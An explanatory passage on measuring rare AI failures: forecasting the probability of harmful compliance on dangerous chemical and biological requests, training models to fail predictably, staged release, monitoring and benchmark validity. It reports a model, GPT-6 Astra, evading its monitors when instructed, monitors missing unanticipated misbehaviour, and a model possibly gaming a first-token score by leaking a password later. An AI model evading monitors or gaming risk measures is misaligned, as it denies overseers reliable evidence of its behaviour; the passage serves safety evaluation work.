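Testing the most dangerous inputs separately can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that one request in 1,000 concerns weapons and that a model passes 10,000 tests on such requests. Its failure rate on them is at most about 3 in 10,000, so these failures make up at most about 3 in 10 million of all requests. This estimate excludes failures on the other 999 in every 1,000 requests. OpenAI considers conventional tests better than simulated traffic for severe but rare risks, which a random sample may miss.

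### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A test without failures still provides some information about rare failures, because some requests come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a request comes by its elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model usually refuses a request but complies once in 10,000 times, a single answer would almost certainly not reveal that it ever complies.

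Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. The team found that its logarithm tends to follow a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line. The method fits the line to the ten riskiest test requests and extends it to the number of requests expected in deployment.

Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the power law it falls by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in requests. For 10,000 requests it would be about 2.7, a probability of roughly 1 in 460, and for 100,000 it would be about 1.8, or 1 in 60. Developers could therefore detect a serious risk from a test that produced no harmful answers.

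Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest request, over all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of these forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

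All of this assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as deployment requests. The study varied only the number of requests. It leaves distribution shift to later work, and notes that attackers adapt to a model and that users try new things with it. A small trial release would supply more realistic requests but could not cover changes over time.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later applied the method to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. This can happen when the test lacks a rare and much riskier kind of request. If one request in 10,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the fitted line describes only the other requests. A deployment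 with a million requests would include about 100 of them.

### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecasting method can predict the risk of unseen requests if that risk is unrelated to the risk of ordinary requests. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small part representing the test and a large part representing deployment. They forecast risk from the small part, measure the forecast's error on the riskiest tasks in the large part, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error.

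A model could make its failures more predictable by failing more often. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new tasks rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. The main method therefore uses only corrections that would lower a task's risk.

In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The special training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to keep the password secret reduced it by a factor of less than 6, although both made the worst leaks about equally unlikely. In a second experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The special training reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to do the task well reduced it by a factor of 15. The special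 training had a clear advantage only after a further statistical correction of the forecasts.

The authors also tested the method under shift by making forecasts from the mildest type of attack on the password alone and checking them against the other types. This shift raised the squared error before training from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error by a factor of 58.7, almost as much as the 60.6 without a shift. If these factors apply to the average errors, the error left under shift was still more than four times as large as without it. The training also needed samples of the other attacks. It can therefore prepare a model for a shift that its developer can sample, but the test doesn't show whether it helps with an unexpected one.

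Training against a risk measure can also make the measure less reliable. The password score was based on only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered its score by leaking the password later in it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

### Staged release and monitoring

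When no test resembles deployment closely enough, a developer can begin with a small deployment and expand it in stages. Suppose each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before. If $n$ uses pass without a serious failure, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$, so the next stage, with $10n$ uses, should have no more than about 30 failures. Going straight from 10,000 tests to 10 million uses could result in up to about 3,000. If a single failure could be a disaster, even 30 may be too many, and a gradual release is no substitute for preventing the failure.

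The calculation also requires that the first users resemble later ones. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, but partners may ask for different things than the public does. Choosing the first users at random from all future users would solve this, except for changes over time. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, then restricted its deployment for a time before more employees could use it as a coding agent.

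Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, because the rates can change even if the model does not. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation.

Developers can monitor a deployed model without labels by comparing new inputs with old ones. This can reveal a new topic or a new group of users, but not that the right answers have changed (concept shift). To detect concept shift, someone has to check a random sample of the model's answers. If accuracy has been 90 per cent and people check 400 answers a week, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a fall to 85 per cent would stand out. With 100 answers, the standard error is 3 points, and the same fall could be chance. Samples of this size will usually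 miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, so developers also run automatic monitors on all or most of the traffic.

Automatic monitors work best on the kinds of misbehaviour their designers anticipated. OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions to see how it would treat an unfamiliar problem. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the serious cases at level 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3, and reviewers mainly read cases at level 3 or 4. OpenAI has since added such monitoring to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and its internal system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so a lack of alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model might be trying to avoid them.

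### From a score to a claim about a capability

All these methods estimate how a model performs on a certain mix of inputs, but people often want to say something broader, for example that a model can program. Psychologists face the same problem with intelligence tests. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning whether its scores justify conclusions about the ability it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies this idea to benchmarks and writes the argument as

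$$M\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

A benchmark score supports a claim about performance in deployment only when combined with assumptions. Whoever makes the claim should state it precisely, list the assumptions under which it follows from the score, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports.

The claim that an agent with a high score on SWE-bench Verified can fix bugs in software projects depends on three conditions. First, for the score to mean anything beyond the benchmark's 500 problems, the problems must be independent of the model's training, and we know that some had leaked. Second, the tests must measure what people mean by fixing a bug (content validity, in the paper's terms). Maintainers turned down many of the passing solutions, which is evidence against this. Third, the result must hold for other projects and programming languages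 (external validity), but agents with similar scores differed widely on rare languages. This leaves a narrower claim, that the agent can often write code that passes the tests for simple bugs in well-known Python projects.

A claim about which model to use needs a further assumption, which the paper calls consequential validity. Its example is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. The model with the lowest average error is not necessarily the best choice for a government deciding on storm warnings, because some errors do more harm than others. The score has to reflect the consequences of the decisions people will base on the forecasts.

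Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in the lives of young people, and every model did poorly. Some wondered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. To conclude that, one would first have to rule out that the sample was too small or that the data lacked relevant facts.
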